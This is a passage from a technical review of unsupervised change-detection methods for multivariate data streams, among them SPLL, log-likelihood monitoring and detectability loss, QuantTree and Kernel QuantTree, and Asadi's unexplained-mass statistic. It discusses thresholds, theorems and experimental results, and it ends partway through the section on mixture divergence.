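Measured by AUC, SPLL performed about as well as Hotelling's test and better than the Kullback-Leibler distance on the original data. On normalised data, it performed better than both. Normalisation probably helped because k-means uses straight-line distances, so a feature with large values can determine the clusters almost by itself, whereas Hotelling's test gives the same result in any units.

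A simulation by Kuncheva and Faithfull shows more clearly what each criterion can detect. They drew 100 points with five features from a Gaussian, then drew a second window that was either unchanged or changed in one of three ways, and repeated this 100 times. Hotelling's test and a test of medians did best when the mean shifted. SPLL did best when they multiplied the data by a random matrix or changed the variances, because it measures spread, while the other two tests compare only the centres of the windows. SPLL's three clusters gave it no advantage, since the old data formed a single Gaussian. The changes were large, however. A typical coordinate of the mean moved by about 2, while most of the variances were below 1.

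### Why low-variance components can help

Kuncheva and Faithfull's paper is mainly about preparing data with principal component analysis before applying SPLL. The analysis rotates the axes of the data so that the first new axis, or component, points in the direction of greatest variance, the second in the direction of greatest remaining variance, and so on. Kuncheva and Faithfull kept the last components instead of the first few, which people usually keep when simplifying data.

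Kuncheva and Faithfull base their argument on the Bhattacharyya distance, which measures how little two distributions overlap. If a Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$ moves by $\Delta$, the distance between its old and new positions is $\Delta^2/(8\sigma^2)$, so the same movement produces a larger distance along a component with less variance. With standard deviations of 3 and 1 along two components, a shift in a random direction produces a larger distance along the second component about 80% of the time. They prove that the low-variance component is also more sensitive to a rotation of the data and to an equal increase in both standard deviations.

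This explanation is incomplete, because the Mahalanobis distance already divides by the variance in every direction. Dropping components also reduces noise. Under ideal conditions, the average of $M$ squared distances over $d$ features has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2d/M}$, so going from 20 features to five halves the noise. A smaller covariance matrix is also easier to estimate. The windows in the experiment had only 50 points, too few for an invertible covariance matrix of the 60 features in one of the datasets.

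The experiment used 35 datasets. For each, Kuncheva and Faithfull drew an old window and compared it with 100 clean and 100 altered windows, and they repeated this 50 times. They altered windows in two ways that imitate equipment faults. The first permuted the values within randomly chosen features, as if some sensors had begun to give random readings in their usual range. The second exchanged whole features, as if signals were leaking into one another. (With few features, this often does nothing. In a four-feature dataset, about 43% of such random exchanges leave every feature in its place.)

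Keeping only the components that account for the last 5% or 10% of the variance gave a significantly higher AUC than the raw data, while keeping all components gave a significantly lower one. The second result is odd, because keeping all components only rotates the data. A rotation preserves all distances between points, so k-means and SPLL should give the same results as on the raw data, apart from the effect of the random starting points of k-means. Kuncheva and Faithfull suggest that the rotation makes the clustering worse. A detail of the implementation, such as how it treats nearly constant features, seems at least as likely an explanation.

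They also trained a classifier on each old window and checked whether high SPLL values coincided with low accuracy. For this test they kept only the components that held the last 5% of the variance. The correlation was significantly stronger with these components than with raw data on 26 of the 35 datasets when they permuted values, and on 32 when they exchanged features. It was significantly weaker on three and two datasets, respectively. On a space shuttle dataset, permuting values gave a correlation of 0.07 with raw data and −0.49 with the selected components. On e-mail spam data, the correlation improved only from −0.05 to −0.16, so SPLL was a poor guide to accuracy there with either input. The method worked most consistently on datasets with several classes of similar size.

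*PCA Feature Extraction for Change Detection in Multidimensional Unlabelled Streaming Data* (Kuncheva and Faithfull, 2012), an earlier version of the study, began with the hypothesis that the high-variance components would work better, but a pilot experiment contradicted it. The main experiment then set some of the features to zero in part of each stream. With a sixth of the features set to zero, the low-variance components did significantly better on 12 of 26 datasets and significantly worse on one. With a quarter set to zero, they did significantly better on 13 and significantly worse on none.

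Kuncheva and Faithfull call all these alterations blind, meaning that they are unrelated to the structure of the data. Natural drift often follows that structure. In the insect trap, for example, a cold night slows all wing beats, which moves many frequency features together. If those features also vary together in normal conditions, the movement lies along a high-variance component, which this method discards.

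### The threshold in the published code

The published MATLAB program, *SPLL.m* (2016), compares the final value to a chi-square distribution with $d$ degrees of freedom and flags a change if the value lies in the top or bottom 5%. With five features, the limits are 1.15 and 11.07.

The chi-square distribution describes a single squared distance, but SPLL is an average of many. In a calculation from the code with five features, 100 points and an ideal model, this average has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 0.32. The upper limit of 11.07 is therefore 19 standard deviations above the mean, whereas the 95% point of the average is 5.53. If the mean of the new data shifts but the covariance matrix stays the same, the expected average rises by the square of the Mahalanobis distance moved. It reaches 5.53 after a shift of 0.73, but 11.07 only after a shift of 2.46.

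Replacing the limit with 5.53 would not solve the problem, because real SPLL values do not average 5. When components overlap, some points lie closer to another component's centre than to their own, so taking the smallest distance lowers the average. For two components with one feature, a standard deviation of 1 and centres two units apart, the average is 0.67 instead of 1 if the centres and the variance are known. K-means partly or wholly offsets this, because it separates overlapping groups and so underestimates their variance, which enlarges the distances.

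Estimation error raises the average, and the effect is large in short windows. The table shows this for ten features and a single ellipse, using the F distribution from the previous section. With three clusters, there are fewer points to estimate each centre, and taking the maximum of two directions raises the result further.

| Points in each window | Expected average without drift | 95% point of the average, ideal model | Upper limit in *SPLL.m* |
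|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 19.2 | 11.5 | 18.3 |
| 50 | 13.2 | 11.1 | 18.3 |
| 100 | 11.4 | 10.7 | 18.3 |
| 500 | 10.2 | 10.3 | 18.3 |

With 25 points, the expected average is above the program's limit even without drift, but with 500 points the limit is so high that only a drastic change could reach it. The ideal threshold assumes that the centre and covariance matrix are known, so it would give false alarms in more than half of drift-free windows of 100 points or fewer.

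Faithfull encountered the short-window problem in his doctoral thesis, *Unsupervised Change Detection in Multivariate Streaming Data*, which Kuncheva supervised. He generated 2,000 observations with ten features and multiplied a stretch of them by a random matrix. With windows of 25 points, the chi-square threshold produced many false alarms, although a plot of SPLL showed the true change clearly. The alarms were much more accurate with windows of 100. Faithfull attributes the difference to the poor estimate of the distribution that 25 noisy points give.

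Kuncheva and Faithfull concede that real data rarely meet SPLL's assumptions, and they leave the choice of threshold to future studies. Their AUC results do not depend on the threshold.

### Thresholds from the data

A permutation test does not require a formula for the distribution of SPLL. The test pools the two windows, randomly splits the points into two new windows of the same sizes, and recomputes SPLL. After many repetitions, it raises an alarm if the original value is higher than, say, 95% of the reshuffled ones. If the observations are independent and their distribution has not changed, every split is equally likely, so the false-alarm rate per window is at most about 5%, however badly the clusters fit. This guarantee does not hold if neighbouring observations are dependent.

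A bootstrap is similar but uses only the old window. It repeatedly draws two samples from $W_1$ with replacement, compares them, and takes a high percentile of the results as the threshold. *On Optimum Thresholding of Multivariate Change Detectors* (Faithfull and Kuncheva, 2014) used 500 repetitions. SPLL clusters both samples each time, so one threshold takes 1,000 runs of k-means. This is practical if the reference window stays fixed, because the program can reuse the threshold. If the reference window moves with the stream, the program has to recompute the threshold at every step. A permutation test always requires this, because it also uses the new window.

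Faithfull and Kuncheva compared the bootstrap with a method that needs less computation, a control chart that sets limits from the mean and standard deviation of SPLL values computed within the old window. They used Kinect depth camera recordings of six people holding five facial expressions for three seconds each. The detectors compared windows of 50 frames, with six facial measurements per frame. SPLL produced no false alarms with either type of threshold, but it missed many changes of expression and was the slowest of the three criteria tested. The Kullback-Leibler distance with a control chart performed best.

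The low sensitivity of SPLL with the control chart may come from how the limits were calculated. The SPLL values without drift came from splitting the old window at different points, in some cases into parts of three and 47 frames. Three frames are too few to estimate a covariance matrix of six measurements, so the distances from such a fit can be very large and raise the upper limit.

In his thesis, Faithfull tested SPLL on videos of six people blinking, with 60 features per frame and windows of 5 to 50 frames. With the chi-square threshold, SPLL raised false alarms on 78% of all frames. He then tried a more flexible approach, passing the SPLL values to a second detector that monitored them as a single series. One such detector, CUSUM, adds up deviations until their sum crosses a limit. It reduced false alarms to 1.6% of frames and missed 10.4% of blinks. A moving-range chart, which monitors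 the jumps between successive values, raised false alarms on 2.1% of frames and missed 9.8% of blinks.

Every window was too short to estimate a covariance matrix for 60 features, so the size of an SPLL value meant very little. Sudden jumps in SPLL still marked most of the blinks.

### Monitoring each feature separately

A simpler alternative is to run a separate one-variable detector on each feature and raise an alarm when enough of them agree. On the blink data, moving-range charts with a 15% agreement threshold missed 2% of blinks and raised false alarms on 2% of frames.

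Faithfull and colleagues tested this idea on 96 datasets. For each stream, they drew 500 observations from some of the classes and then switched to the remaining classes, either abruptly or over 100 or 300 observations. They ran each of 88 detectors 100 times on every dataset with each type of change. Most of the detectors were ensembles that applied one detector to every feature, with agreement thresholds from 1% to 50%.

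The best ensembles used ADWIN or SEED. ADWIN keeps a window of recent values and looks for a point that splits it into two parts with clearly different averages. SEED does the same but considers splits only between blocks of data. ADWIN with a 1% agreement threshold raised no false alarms in nearly all runs and missed 6% of changes. SEED with a 5% threshold raised no false alarms in 96% of runs and missed 5% of changes.

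SPLL ranked 34th of 88 on a measure combining time between false alarms with detection delay, and 47th on one combining false alarms with missed changes. Hotelling's test came 21st and 30th, and the Kullback-Leibler distance 47th and 68th. These ranks may be unreliable because the table appears to have misprints. It lists the same time between false alarms and the same delay for SPLL as for a CUSUM ensemble in 13th place. On a further dataset of attacks on a computer network, SPLL ranked 14th for false alarms and missed changes, close to the other two multivariate detectors.

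The poor result may be due as much to the threshold as to the criterion. Faithfull's thesis, which includes the same experiment, describes SPLL with the chi-square threshold, and his blink study shows how much a different decision rule can improve SPLL.

The test also favoured the ensembles because replacing one set of classes with another usually changes the averages of individual features, which is what ADWIN and SEED detect. In Kuncheva and Faithfull's permutation experiment, by contrast, every feature in the altered window kept the same values and only the relations between features changed, so a detector that monitors the average of each feature cannot find the change.

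## Monitoring the log-likelihood as the number of features grows

SPLL replaces the likelihood of a point with a distance that is quicker to compute. A more direct detector uses the log-likelihood itself. It fits a density $\phi_0$ to the reference data, computes $\mathcal{L}(x)=\log\phi_0(x)$ for every observation, and compares the values in a window of old observations with those in a recent window. Each observation is reduced to a single number, so the comparison can use any test for one variable, such as the t-test, which compares averages, or the Lepage test, which uses ranks to compare both level and spread.

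In *Change Detection in Multivariate Datastreams*, Alippi, Boracchi and colleagues (2015) proved that a change of fixed size becomes harder for such detectors to detect as the number of features $d$ grows, even if the detector uses the exact $\phi_0$. They call this detectability loss.

### The theorem

The theorem needs a measure of how large a change is. Alippi and colleagues use the symmetric Kullback-Leibler divergence between the old density $\phi_0$ and the new density $\phi_1$:

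$$\mathrm{sKL}(\phi_0,\phi_1)=\int \phi_0\log\frac{\phi_0}{\phi_1}\,dx+\int \phi_1\log\frac{\phi_1}{\phi_0}\,dx.$$

The first integral is the average evidence per observation against $\phi_1$ when the data come from $\phi_0$, and the second is the average evidence against $\phi_0$ when the data come from $\phi_1$. If a Gaussian's mean shifts and its covariance stays the same, sKL equals the squared Mahalanobis distance between the old and new means. With one feature, a shift of one standard deviation gives an sKL of 1.

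They also need a measure of how visible the change is in the log-likelihood, for which they use a signal-to-noise ratio:

$$\mathrm{SNR}=\frac{\big(E_0[\mathcal{L}]-E_1[\mathcal{L}]\big)^2}{\mathrm{var}_0[\mathcal{L}]+\mathrm{var}_1[\mathcal{L}]}.$$

The subscripts 0 and 1 mean before and after the change. For two windows of $n$ points each, the t-statistic comparing their average log-likelihoods is about $\sqrt{n\cdot\mathrm{SNR}}$.

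The theorem states that for Gaussian data,

$$\mathrm{SNR}\le\frac{C}{d},\qquad C=2\,\mathrm{sKL}^2.$$

The proof first shows that the average log-likelihood cannot fall by more than sKL. Rotating or shifting a density does not change its entropy, so the fall equals the second integral in the definition of sKL, and the first integral cannot be negative. The proof then finds the variance of the noise. For Gaussian data, $\mathcal{L}$ is a constant minus half the squared Mahalanobis distance. This squared distance has variance $2d$, so $\mathcal{L}$ has variance $d/2$. Dividing the largest possible squared signal by this variance gives the bound.

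The result requires independent observations and a change that is a rotation, a shift or both. Alippi and colleagues exclude changes in overall spread because a detector can find them from the length of the data vectors. The result also does not cover re-weighting drift, which can raise the average log-likelihood, whereas a rotation or shift can only lower it. The average rose in the earlier example, where the larger of two clusters grew from 70% to 90% of the data. The proof covers Gaussian data, and the same argument works for other distributions if the features are independent, because their variances then add.

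The most important condition is that sKL stays the same as $d$ grows. This is the case when engineers keep adding healthy sensors to a machine with one faulty sensor. The new sensors add noise to the log-likelihood but no information about the fault, so the fault becomes harder to detect. If the fault affects every sensor, it becomes easier to detect as $d$ grows. For example, if each of $d$ independent features shifts by a tenth of a standard deviation and the windows hold 500 points, the expected t-statistic is 0.11 for one feature and 1.1 for 100, because sKL is a hundred times larger.

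### A shift of length 1

Take $d$ independent features with variance 1, and move their mean by a distance of 1 in any direction, so that sKL is 1. The average squared distance from the old mean rises from $d$ to $d+1$, which lowers the average log-likelihood by 0.5. The variance of the log-likelihood is $d/2$ before the change and $d/2+1$ after it. The signal-to-noise ratio is therefore

$$\mathrm{SNR}=\frac{0.25}{d+1}.$$

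This is less than an eighth of the theorem's upper bound, $2/d$, but it shrinks at the same rate for large $d$.

The table gives the expected results for two windows of 500 points and a false-alarm rate of 5% per comparison. Power is the probability that the test detects the change. The last two columns show Hotelling's test for a difference between the window means, with a known covariance matrix.

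| Features | Expected t-statistic of the log-likelihood | Power of the t-test | Expected Hotelling $T^2$ | 95% threshold for $T^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.9 | nearly 100% | 251 | 3.8 |
| 10 | 3.4 | 96% | 260 | 18.3 |
| 100 | 1.1 | 30% | 350 | 124.3 |

With 100 features, the log-likelihood test misses the shift more than two-thirds of the time. Each window would need about 25,000 points to bring the t-statistic back to 7.9.

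Hotelling's test on the same 1,000 points would almost never miss the shift. Its statistic is

$$T^2=250\,(\bar x_1-\bar x_2)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(\bar x_1-\bar x_2),$$

where $\bar x_1$ and $\bar x_2$ are the window means. Without drift, it averages 100 for 100 features. The shift adds 250, which puts the expected value 6.5 standard deviations above the threshold. Estimating the covariance matrix from the two windows changes little: the threshold rises to about 140 and the expected value to about 389.

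This happens because, as with window means, the log-likelihood squares each point's deviation before averaging, while Hotelling's test averages first. Each method's margin over the noise shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt d$, but the margin for Hotelling's test starts about 16 times as large.

Alippi and colleagues describe detectability loss both as an intrinsic worsening of the detection problem and as a limitation of log-likelihood monitoring. The example supports the second description, because the data still contain the information needed to detect the shift but the log-likelihood does not preserve it. If the direction of the shift were known in advance, a test on the data projected onto that direction would have an expected t-statistic of 15.8 for any number of features.

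However, Hotelling's test cannot replace the log-likelihood test in general, because it responds only to changes in the mean. Suppose two features with variance 1 change from a correlation of 0.9 to −0.9 while their means stay the same. The average squared distance under the old model rises from 2 to 19. A log-likelihood test would detect this within a few observations, but there is no mean shift for Hotelling's test to detect.

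### Experiments on Gaussian streams

Alippi and colleagues tested the theorem on artificial Gaussian streams with 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 128 features, with 10,000 runs for each number of features. Each stream had 500 points before the change and 500 after. The change combined a random rotation with a shift, which they adjusted to keep sKL at 1. They applied a one-sided t-test and a Lepage test to the log-likelihoods, with a false-alarm rate of 5%.

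The power of both tests fell substantially as the number of features grew, even when the log-likelihood was computed from the true density. The theorem covers only the average log-likelihood, but the Lepage test, which compares the spread of the log-likelihoods as well as their level, also lost power.

Estimating the density made detection even harder, particularly when the training set had 100 points in total rather than 100 per feature. A calculation for the shift example suggests that, with 64 features, fitting the Gaussian to 100 points lowers the typical t-statistic by roughly 40%, while fitting it to 6,400 points lowers it by less than 1%. With 100 points, the estimated covariance matrix gives some directions far too much weight, and with 128 features it is not invertible. A larger reference sample can remove this additional loss, but not the loss that occurs even when the density is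 known.

### Mixtures and real data

The log-likelihood of a Gaussian mixture has no simple variance formula, so Alippi and colleagues used simulations to measure the variance of two common approximations. One keeps only the component that gives a point the highest likelihood, as SPLL does. The other averages the log-likelihoods of all components, weighted by their shares of the data. For mixtures of two equally weighted components, both variances grew in proportion to the number of features. The average varied much more because it also includes a point's distance from clusters it does not belong to.

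The real data came from the Particle collection, which has 93,108 records of 50 measurements each from a physics experiment, and the Wine collection, which has 11 laboratory measurements for each of 3,258 white wines. Cross-validation selected two mixture components for Particle and four for Wine. For each number of features, the researchers drew that many features at random, fitted a mixture to 200 points per feature, and tested a stream of 1,000 points whose second half they had rotated and shifted. They repeated this 5,000 times.

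Power fell steadily on both datasets, and Alippi and colleagues report that it had almost halved at about ten features. Power falls much more slowly in the shift example, where the t-test still has a power of 96% at ten features. For the power to drop to 50%, the log-likelihood would need about four times the variance it has for Gaussian data. Heavy tails could cause this larger variance, and so could differences between the components of a mixture, which can give the log-likelihood several peaks. The Lepage test did better than the t-test on these data, probably because of such peaks.

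The formula for the single-component approximation may also have contributed to the decline on real data. As printed, it multiplies each point's log-likelihood by the number of components times the weight of the chosen component. In a correct upper bound, this factor belongs inside the logarithm. The error has no effect in the simulations, where the factor is 1, but with unequal weights it would put points from different clusters on different scales. If the program used the printed formula, part of the decline is an artefact.

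The real-data changes were also artificial. Their size was 1 as measured by a mixture fitted to the whole dataset, so it stayed constant only to the extent that the mixture fit the data well. The experiment confirms that the loss also occurs in non-Gaussian streams, but it is weaker evidence about how fast natural drift becomes undetectable.

### QuantTree: thresholds that do not depend on the data

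Log-likelihood monitoring has another weakness, which is unrelated to the number of features: the distribution of the scores depends on the reference distribution, so a threshold that suits one stream may not suit another. Boracchi, Carrera and colleagues (2018), in *QuantTree*, avoid this by counting how many points of a window fall into each of $K$ bins. They construct the bins as follows:

1. Choose a feature at random, and choose its low or its high end at random.
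2. Cut off the most extreme $1/K$ of the reference points at that end. The region beyond the cut is the first bin.
3. Repeat with the remaining points, cutting off the same number each time, until there are $K$ bins.

For a window of $\nu$ points with $y_k$ points in bin $k$, the detector computes the Pearson statistic

$$T=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{(y_k-\nu/K)^2}{\nu/K}.$$

Without drift, $T$ has the same distribution for every continuous reference distribution. With 4,096 reference points and 32 bins, for example, the first bin holds the 128 lowest readings of some feature. The true probability of this bin is unknown, but it follows a beta distribution with a mean of 3.1% and a standard deviation of 0.27 percentage points, whatever the shape of the feature's distribution, because the cut depends only on the order of the readings. The remaining points are again a random sample from the remaining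 region, so the same argument applies to every later bin.

The threshold therefore depends only on the number of reference points, the window size and the target probabilities of the bins. Boracchi and colleagues computed thresholds by simulating 2.5 million cases with a single, uniformly distributed feature. For 4,096 reference points, 32 bins and windows of 64 points, the threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate per window is 46. The chi-square formula gives 45.0, which is slightly too low because the formula ignores the uncertainty in the bin probabilities.

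Because QuantTree counts the points in each bin, it is also sensitive to re-weighting drift. If two well-separated clusters hold 70% and 30% of the data and then swap shares, the expected statistic for a window of 64 points is about 79, far above the threshold. But the outer bins extend to infinity, so a reading far beyond the reference data counts the same as an ordinary reading in that bin.

In tests on Gaussian data with 2 to 64 features, QuantTree kept its average false-alarm rate below the 5% target. A t-test on the log-likelihood did not control its rate properly, even though it used the right type of density model, because log-likelihoods are not normally distributed. QuantTree's power still fell as the number of features grew with sKL held constant, so it does not solve detectability loss.

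The log-likelihood can still be used despite the threshold problem. If the model is fitted to a separate reference sample, the statistic of a rank test such as Lepage's has the same distribution for any continuous scores when there is no drift. *Change Detection in Multivariate data streams* (Nogara Notarianni, Leveni and colleagues) includes a detector that applies a sequential version of this test to log-likelihoods. In most of the paper's experiments, the detector's average time between false alarms matched the target.

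### Kernel QuantTree

QuantTree's straight cuts along single features fit correlated data poorly. *Kernel QuantTree* (Stucchi, Rizzo and colleagues, 2023) replaces them with regions around selected reference points. Each region extends just far enough to include the required share of the remaining reference points. Distances can be Euclidean, Mahalanobis, or a weighted Mahalanobis distance based on a four-component Gaussian mixture. A final bin collects everything outside these regions, including points far from all the reference data. With 16 bins and windows of 128, this bin normally receives eight points, but it would receive about 20 if a tenth of the window lay far from the reference data.

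Stucchi and colleagues compared the methods on windows of 128 points, with 4,096 reference points and a target false-alarm rate of 5% per window. The table shows selected results, with the false-alarm rate followed by the window-level AUC. SPLL used a t-test to set its threshold, and Kernel QuantTree used the weighted distance.

| Data | Features | SPLL | QuantTree | Kernel QuantTree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
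| Protein | 9 | 13.2%, 0.92 | 5.0%, 0.90 | 5.0%, 0.99 |
| Credit cards | 28 | 8.7%, 0.60 | 4.8%, 0.70 | 5.1%, 1.00 |
| Insects, first temperature change | 33 | 5.9%, 0.81 | 4.9%, 1.00 | 5.2%, 0.99 |
| Insects, third temperature change | 33 | 6.1%, 0.75 | 4.9%, 0.98 | 5.2%, 0.99 |
| Particle | 50 | 5.9%, 0.84 | 4.9%, 0.89 | 5.8%, 0.99 |

Kernel QuantTree with the weighted distance had the best average rank of the ten detectors. The insect results are the most informative because temperature caused those changes, while the researchers created the others in the table by shifting the data. On the insects, plain QuantTree did about as well as the kernel version. Density Tree, a histogram method that places its cuts to reduce entropy, had an AUC of 1.00 for all five temperature changes, but its false-alarm rate was about 7.6%.

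### What the guarantee still requires

Kernel QuantTree's guarantee is weaker with Mahalanobis distances, because the proof treats the distance function as fixed, while these distances are learned from the same reference points that determine the bins. In a supplementary simulation by Stucchi and colleagues with 128 Gaussian features and 4,096 reference points, the false-alarm rate was 4.9% with Euclidean distances, 16.5% with Mahalanobis distances and 77.7% with weighted Mahalanobis distances. With 16,384 reference points, the two Mahalanobis rates fell to 5.3% and 5.5%, respectively.

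The failure is more likely due to the bias described earlier for Hotelling's chart, which here sends too many new points into the final bin, than to poorly conditioned covariance matrices, the cause Stucchi and colleagues give. Such matrices have variances that differ enormously between directions, which the condition number measures. With the larger sample, the average condition number fell only from 344 to 307, while the false-alarm rate fell from 77.7% to 5.5%. Learning the distances from one part of the reference data and the bins from another should remove the bias, but it leaves a smaller sample for each.

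Both methods also assume that the features are continuous. Repeated values create ties that a cut cannot divide evenly, so the researchers added a little random noise to several datasets. A distribution-free threshold does not correct for contaminated or unrepresentative reference data.

A guarantee per window does not determine how often alarms occur in continuous use. *Nonparametric and Online Change Detection in Multivariate Datastreams using QuantTree* (Frittoli, Carrera and Boracchi, 2022) introduced QT-EWMA, which controls the average time until a false alarm instead. It updates a weighted average of each bin's share after every observation, giving recent observations more weight. Even with an average of 1,000 observations until a false alarm, the chance of one within the first 300 is 26%. Nogara Notarianni and colleagues extended the method to Kernel QuantTree and mostly obtained shorter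 detection delays. But 4,096 reference points were too few to control false alarms on two datasets with about 50 features, and delays still grew with the number of features when sKL stayed the same.

All these thresholds assume independent observations. In the insect experiments, the researchers drew points at random from each temperature period, which removed any dependence between neighbouring readings. In *Sequential Testing on Complex and High Dimensional Data Streams*, Stamtelis and Koutsopoulos (2026) propose a different score for streams with such dependence. They train a model to predict each observation from earlier ones and monitor its errors, which should be nearly independent if the model has learned the regular patterns. Their method also reduces each observation to one number, and they acknowledge that it can miss a change that makes the errors smaller.

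## Unexplained mass: counting points outside every mixture component

A fall in average log-likelihood tells an operator that a window looks unusual, but not how much of it is unusual or in what way. Asadi proposes a statistic that is easier to read, the share of a window that lies outside every component of a Gaussian mixture fitted to normal data. Asadi calls it the unexplained mass. A value of 0.10 means that a tenth of the recent observations resemble no known kind of normal data. For a window of $m$ points,

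$$U_\tau=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbf{1}\Big[\min_k \Delta_k(x_i)>\tau\Big].$$

Here $\Delta_k(x)$ is the Mahalanobis distance (not squared) of $x$ from component $k$, and $\tau$ is a radius. The bracket equals 1 if $x$ is farther than $\tau$ from every component and 0 otherwise.

Unlike SPLL, Asadi's method counts points instead of averaging squared distances and gives each component its own covariance matrix. When it raises an alarm, the program can also list the points outside every component, along with the component nearest to each.

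Asadi chooses the number of components $K$ by minimising the Bayesian information criterion,

$$\mathrm{BIC}(K)=-2\log\hat L(K)+p_K\log N,$$

where $\hat L(K)$ is the highest likelihood found with $K$ components, $p_K$ the number of parameters and $N$ the number of reference points. The price of a component depends heavily on the number of features. KDD-http, a set of network connection records, has three features and about 33,900 reference points. One more component adds ten parameters, so it has to raise the total log-likelihood by 52, or 0.0015 per point. Optdigits, a set of handwritten digits, has 64 features and about 3,040 reference points. There a component adds 2,145 parameters and has to raise the log-likelihood by 2.8 per point.

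On KDD-http, the criterion selected nine components, five of which account for 99% of the data. The other four still affect the unexplained mass, because it is calculated without the component weights. A point near a component that holds 0.1% of the reference data counts as explained, just like a point near the largest one.

### Why a radius of three fails

Three standard deviations is a customary limit for a single measurement, and about 0.3% of normal values lie beyond it. Each added feature gives a normal point another direction in which to deviate. With $d$ features, its squared distance from the centre of its component averages $d$, so the typical distance is about $\sqrt d$. Under an ideal model, in which every point comes from a correctly estimated Gaussian component far from the others, the share of normal points beyond a radius of three is 0.3% with one feature, 17% with six, 44%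 with nine and 91% with 16. With 36 features, only about one normal point in a million lies within that radius, so every window has an unexplained mass of 1, whether or not anything has changed.

With nine features, the typical distance reaches the radius of three, and about 44% of normal points fall outside. Asadi writes that essentially every point does so from about nine features, but the share rises more slowly than that. The statistic can still work with nine features. In a window of 500 points, replacing 10% of the points with distant anomalies raises the expected share outside from 44% to 49%, which would give an AUC of about 0.97. With 16 features, the same change raises the share only from 91.3% to 92.2%, for an AUC of about 0.69.

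The remedy is a radius that grows with the number of features:

$$\tau_d=\sqrt{\chi^2_d(0.99)}.$$

This is the 99% chi-square threshold from Hotelling's chart, with a square root because $\tau$ applies to the distance rather than its square. Under the ideal model, it leaves 1% of normal points outside for any $d$. The radii below are square roots of the values in a standard *Chi-Squared Critical Value Table*. The AUCs come from Asadi and are for windows in which 10% of the points are anomalies.

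| Data | Features | Normal points beyond 3, ideal model | Calibrated radius | AUC, radius 3 | AUC, calibrated radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KDD-http | 3 | 2.9% | 3.37 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| KDD-smtp | 3 | 2.9% | 3.37 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Mammography | 6 | 17% | 4.10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Shuttle | 9 | 44% | 4.65 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Pendigits | 16 | 91% | 5.66 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Satellite | 36 | over 99.9% | 7.66 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
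| Optdigits | 64 | over 99.9% | 9.65 | 0.50 | 0.89 |

The new radius improves separation from chance to perfect on Satellite and from chance to 0.89 on Optdigits. The average on Pendigits stays at 0.87, but the standard deviation across the five repetitions grows from 0.04 to 0.20, so at least one repetition must have scored much lower than the rest.

The old radius did better on Pendigits than the ideal model predicts, because real components are not Gaussian. On Mammography, about 4% of the points in clean windows lay beyond a distance of three, compared with a predicted 17%, and the median distance of normal points was 1.4 instead of 2.3. A few extreme values probably inflate the fitted variances, which reduces the computed distances of most other points. The calibrated radius would therefore leave 1% of normal points outside if the components were Gaussian, but the share can differ on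 real data.

### The comparison with other detectors

Asadi fitted each mixture to 60% of the normal points in a dataset and drew test windows from the remaining normal points and the labelled anomalies. Each dataset was tested with five random seeds, and each seed had 40 clean windows and 40 contaminated ones of 500 points each. Anomalies made up 10% of each contaminated window in the main test and 2%, 5% and 20% in further runs.

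The main competing method was maximum mean discrepancy, which measures how much more alike two points from the same sample are, on average, than two points from different samples. The others included a classifier trained to tell the window from the reference sample, a test along principal components, and sliced Wasserstein distance, which compares the two samples along 128 random directions. They also included LSDD, which estimates the difference between two densities directly, and QuantTree and EI-kMeans, which count points in bins. As a control, Asadi scored each window by its average negative log-likelihood under the same mixture.

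The table gives the lowest and mean AUC over the seven datasets. The means at 10% are calculated from Asadi's results for the individual datasets.

| Detector | Reference data | Lowest AUC, 10% | Mean AUC, 10% | Mean AUC, 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unexplained mass, calibrated | full training set | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.86 |
| Average negative log-likelihood | full training set | 0.55 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
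| Maximum mean discrepancy | 500 points | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.60 |
| Sliced Wasserstein | 500 points | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.73 |
| Principal components | 500 points | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.57 |
| Classifier | 500 points | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.60 |
| LSDD | 500 points | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.54 |
| SPLL | 500 points | 0.41 | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| QuantTree | full training set | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.55–0.58 |
| EI-kMeans | full training set | 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.55–0.58 |

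At 10%, the unexplained mass was best or tied for best on five of the seven datasets, but maximum mean discrepancy had a slightly higher mean. Asadi advises treating differences of up to about 0.05 as ties, so the leading methods performed about equally well.

SPLL scored 0.98 or more on four datasets, but only 0.78 on Shuttle, 0.71 on KDD-http and 0.41 on Optdigits. Asadi blames the Optdigits result on a nearly singular covariance matrix, which is plausible with 500 reference points and 64 features. A nearly singular matrix cannot explain the low score on KDD-http, which has only three features. The shared covariance matrix is a more likely cause there, since clusters of network records can differ greatly in spread.

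The detectors' AUCs diverge when anomalies make up 2% of a window, or ten points in 500. The unexplained mass had an average AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.73 for sliced Wasserstein, the best detector that does not fit a mixture to the whole training set. On Shuttle, the unexplained mass still had an AUC of 1.00, against 0.64 for maximum mean discrepancy. SPLL did better than the unexplained mass on Pendigits and Satellite.

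Counting points outside every component helps when anomalies are few. Under the ideal model, a clean window has about five points outside the calibrated radius, with a standard deviation of 2.2. Ten distant anomalies raise the count to about 15, more than four standard deviations above the clean mean. In QuantTree with 32 bins, the expected count is 15.6 points per bin. If all ten anomalies fall into one bin, QuantTree's Pearson statistic rises by about 6, less than its standard deviation of 7.9 in clean windows.

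The control, average negative log-likelihood, also reached 0.86 at 2%, so the advantage comes from fitting a model to plenty of normal data and scoring each point against it, rather than from counting itself. A count gives every outside point the same weight, while an average can be dominated by a few normal points with very low likelihood. This may be why the average fell to 0.55 on Optdigits at 10%, where the count reached 0.89. But counting also ignores unusual points that fall within the radius, and the average did better on Pendigits, with 1.00 against 0.87.

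Asadi also tried fitting a new mixture $g$ to each window and comparing it with the reference mixture $f$. The Kullback-Leibler divergence has no exact formula for mixtures, so Asadi used the Cauchy-Schwarz divergence,

$$D_{\mathrm{CS}}(f,g)=-\log\frac{\int f g\,dx}{\sqrt{\int f^2dx\int g^2dx}}.$$

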